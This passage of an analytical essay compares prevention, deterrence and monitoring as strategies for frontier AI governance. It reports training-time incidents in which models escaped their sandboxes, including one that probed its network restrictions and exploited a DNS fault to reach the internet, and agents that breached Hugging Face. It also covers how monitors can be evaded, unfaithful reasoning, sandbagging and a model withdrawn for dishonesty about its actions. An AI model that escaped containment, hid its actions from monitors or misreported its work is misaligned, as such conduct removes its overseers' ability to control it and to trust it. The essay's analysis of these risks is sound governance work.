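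An ability gets onto the tracked list only if the risk is plausible, severe, new, measurable, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is sensible for a plan that depends on measurement, but it can exclude abilities that lack good tests. In 2025 OpenAI put sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, on a separate list of research topics because the company did not yet have mature tests for it. The same list included a model's ability to copy itself and to undermine safeguards. People who fear losing control of AI would want to watch these abilities most closely.

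The thresholds govern decisions that take weeks or months, but during a training run a company may have only minutes to act. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, one layer of the system looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the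 run.

OpenAI replayed the July incident with this monitoring switched on. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the people who built the monitoring knew what had happened.

Outsiders depend on what an AI company shows them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) "deep access" to its unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI made the promise partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026.

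### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which from 2028 will make it the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

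The California and New York laws require companies to publish their policies on catastrophic risk but largely let them choose their own thresholds. The reporting deadlines are also too long to help anyone intervene. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed a little over 30 hours, so a report filed after 72 hours could have reached the state once the breach was over. Such reports are useful for learning from an incident and for checking later whether the company kept its commitments.

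They also concentrate on finished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to the California law and the European Union's AI Act, covers models the company has released and only some risks from models it uses internally. The escapes of July and September 2026 both involved models that OpenAI was still testing or training.

### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to prepare far more than this while restricting very little. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, rest the proposal on four assumptions:

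1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it will bring.
3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it will take years.

The fourth matters most. Governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers, and if they wait until the danger is unmistakable, they will finish too late. So they should start now, but not impose heavy rules yet.

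Winter and Bullock argue against both leaving AI to the market and regulating it strictly early on. They say people who would leave it to the market usually doubt that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anyone would leave nuclear weapons to the market. They oppose strict early regulation because governments predict technology badly. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, regulated home taping, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Rules are also hard to undo once institutions have formed around them. Winter and Bullock add that if only democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and that powerful AI might itself avert a nuclear war or a pandemic.

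They admit that nobody can calculate whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and instead rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That record is weak evidence about a technology that might kill everyone.

The proposal is "radical" because it would have governments spend almost without limit, on the grounds that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would repay the expense a thousand times over. This argument comes close to Pascal's mugging, though a government that wastes money on testing laboratories loses much less than one that wrongly bans a technology.

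The decision rule shows why both sides have reason to want such preparation. In the earlier example, with w at 0.3, waiting had an expected cost of 71.2 and acting early a cost of 60. Suppose a programme that costs 2 raises w to 0.5. Waiting then costs 52 + 2 = 54 and is the better choice. But trained inspectors and good records of chips would also help an early treaty to work. If the same programme raised e from 0.6 to 0.7, acting early would cost 50 + 2 = 52, slightly less than waiting. So preparing improves both options but does not settle whether to act now. Winter and Bullock make a similar appeal to supporters of a ban, who could back these measures while still campaigning for a treaty that has no realistic chance in the near future.

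### The autumn of 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI gave a model in training a search exercise to do offline. When ordinary searches failed, the model began probing its network restrictions. It found a fault in the system that translates website names into addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 more messages asking for help with its task.

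The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, they should have stopped it within half an hour. Little harm resulted, since the model was only trying to get help with its search, but a model trying to copy itself elsewhere would have had two extra hours to do so.

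OpenAI had justified the exercise with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The company said its case assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Its most advanced models now train with no live internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That should prevent a repeat of the failed switch,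 but someone still has to give the order.

The September pause and, in large part, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August were responses to things that had already happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the August pause to an incident, early evidence concerning its Critical threshold, and rapid progress inside the company.

OpenAI's next decision came at an earlier stage, before anyone outside the company had been harmed. About a week after announcing the September pause, it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without asking the user. OpenAI gave up fairly little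 by cancelling, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before and hoped to reuse the new model's foundations.

Anthropic acted on a forecast. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said its models had not reached this point. It then let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examine its internal data for 11 weeks. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as before October 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

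Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its policy allows either basis.

This is close to prevention in timing, because Anthropic treated the danger as present before it thought the evidence showed it, but it is much milder in substance. Anthropic has promised that by the time it reaches the threshold, it will make its AI harder to steal and monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, but it has not promised to stop. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the forecast and thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

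### Missed signs

Monitors can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks and saw kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Learning this way works if the first failure is small. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

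OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing. The company has tried to train its models in ways that give them little reason to hide their intentions in that reasoning. If this training fails, the monitoring system could work as designed and still report nothing.

Tests of ability have a different problem, which is that models outgrow them. In November METR reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By November this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives one METR estimate that runs from 5 hours to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom,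 and at November's pace models would need more than a year to get from one to the other. If a threshold falls within the range, a model may have crossed it months ago or may still be months away from it.

The writer Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work because they favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle inside the company with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the well-known forecasts imply. If he is right, triggers based on test scores would go off too early, and these false alarms would give developers good reason to distrust later ones.

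### Thresholds that move

Companies set their own thresholds, judge whether they have crossed them, and can revise them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped covering persuasion and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

Judging whether a company has crossed a threshold is as difficult as writing the rule that sets it. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that it did not adequately support Anthropic's claims about automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents and questions too coarse to show much. In METR's later study, the likely speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is 2, so two honest people could read the same data and disagree about whether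 Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so the public has to trust METR's judgement.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company's central business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. On this reading, the event that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a warning is also its main commercial goal. He also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A company has the most reason to give itself the benefit of the doubt about a trigger that would make it lose its lead, which is an argument for having auditors or officials decide whether the trigger has been met.

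### Action that comes too slowly

A trigger has to go off early enough for the response to work, which is surprisingly early when growth is exponential. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare restrictions, and the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months. That length would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so to be ready for models that can do 100 days of skilled work on their own, the government would have to start when models could do one day's work. Those models would look useful and fairly harmless, and the officials who started would be accused of acting on speculation, as supporters of a ban are now.

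If the government needed only two months to respond, it could wait until models were at about two-thirds of the dangerous level. Preparation matters so much to the strategy because each month cut from the response lets the government set the trigger closer to the dangerous level, where the evidence is better and fewer people will dispute it.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises to find out how officials might respond when a sign appears. It started from the view that US government policy on AGI will probably develop through crises rather than mainly in advance. In each two-hour session, participants play the president's senior national security advisers and face a crisis that develops over two rounds.

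RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. In the first round, a cyberattack of unknown origin takes over self-driving cars, drones and the controls of water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. In the second round, a week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible and are spreading around the world.

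The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move against China before it could act elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so an alarm that showed only that something terrible was happening was not enough for them to choose a response. They found a few responses that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications. Fear of another attack made them more willing to take aggressive and disruptive steps.

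RAND ran Two Moonshots, its exercise on rival AGI projects, six times. The exercise begins with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government help. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted to act faster than normal government procedures allow. Those more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

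A third scenario concerned the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND ran it ten times with 119 participants, whose highest priority was better early warning. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three similar sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, in which criminals exploited a government-backed AI model. The officials lost the leverage they had been relying on when a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safeguards, and could be downloaded by anyone. A trigger is of little use if there is no developer a government can give orders to.

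Exercises cannot show what real governments would do. These sessions began after the damage, so they tested response but not detection. The designers also spared participants the hardest part by telling them the culprit's identity after a week. Even with that help, many participants in the Robot Insurgency thought an effective response to a rogue AI that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible. This supports the case for prevention, at least for a danger that stays hidden until it has spread widely.

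### Resilience and "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case against planning for such a sudden disaster. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and accept that it may transform society but expect this to take decades.

They separate inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from people adopting those products and changing how they work. Methods can improve quickly, but the later steps are slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous,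 with good reason. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, so these delays give society time to correct mistakes. Their example of regulation is the response to the 2010 "flash crash", when share prices collapsed within minutes, partly, it is thought, because of automated trading. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These combine monitoring with a trigger, and regulators could design them after the crash because the market recovered.

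Two policies follow. The first is to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, so that governments find out which kind of technology they are dealing with. The second is resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. They warn that drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, because its real dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality. Resilience would help under either view. The participants in the Robot Insurgency asked for similar measures, including secure communications and backup systems for finance, food and health care.

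Narayanan and Kapoor's essay faces two fundamental objections. First, the incidents of July and September 2026 happened inside a developer's own systems, during testing and training, before any hospital or factory had adopted the model, so slow adoption gave no protection. Second, if AI does most of the work of improving AI, the slow adoption they expect may matter less, because a single company can adopt its own models for research as fast as it likes. They have little reason to plan for superintelligence because they reject the usual idea of it as incoherent, but someone who thinks it possible will want more than resilience.

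### What watching can teach

Unlike a ban, monitoring leaves a record of incidents. By October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and California's lawsuit against the company cites 80 incidents. Outsiders can examine the cause of each incident, the response and often the repair. This gives monitoring an advantage with voters, who can see that there was something to catch. However, the record includes only what someone detected.

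Monitoring can also show that a danger was small, which a strict ban cannot. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that models built with present methods will turn out to be dangerous. Suppose also that good tests would find clear signs of danger in 60% of model generations if the models are dangerous, and misleading signs in 10% if they are harmless. After one generation with no signs, the estimated chance of danger falls from 50% to about 31%, and after three it falls to about 8%. A government could then relax with some justification.

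If dangerous models could hide, so that the tests caught them only 15% of the time, three clean generations would lower the belief only to about 46%. People who trust the tests and people who don't will therefore draw different conclusions from the same clean record. Testing the tests, for example by planting faults for the monitors to find, would narrow their disagreement more than another year of good results.

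The table compares monitoring with the other two strategies. It describes each separately, although a government could combine them, for instance by building the means for a halt while it monitors.

| | Prevention | Deterrence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed in advance | Enough reason to think the danger likely, and a limit that is safely below it | What rivals are building and how close they are | Which signs come before disaster, and tests that reveal them |
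| Cost if the danger is unreal | High: lost or late benefits, intrusive enforcement | Low while nobody attacks, very high if someone attacks by mistake | Low: tests, staff, short pauses and some false alarms |
| Result if the danger arrives without warning | People may be safe, if the limits held | Little help against an accident, and rivals may strike too late | Probably failure, because nobody acts in time |
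| Visibility of success | Poor: nothing happens, apart from any cheating that inspectors catch | Poor: a rival holds back, or never meant to act | Better: a record of problems found and fixed, though not of those missed |
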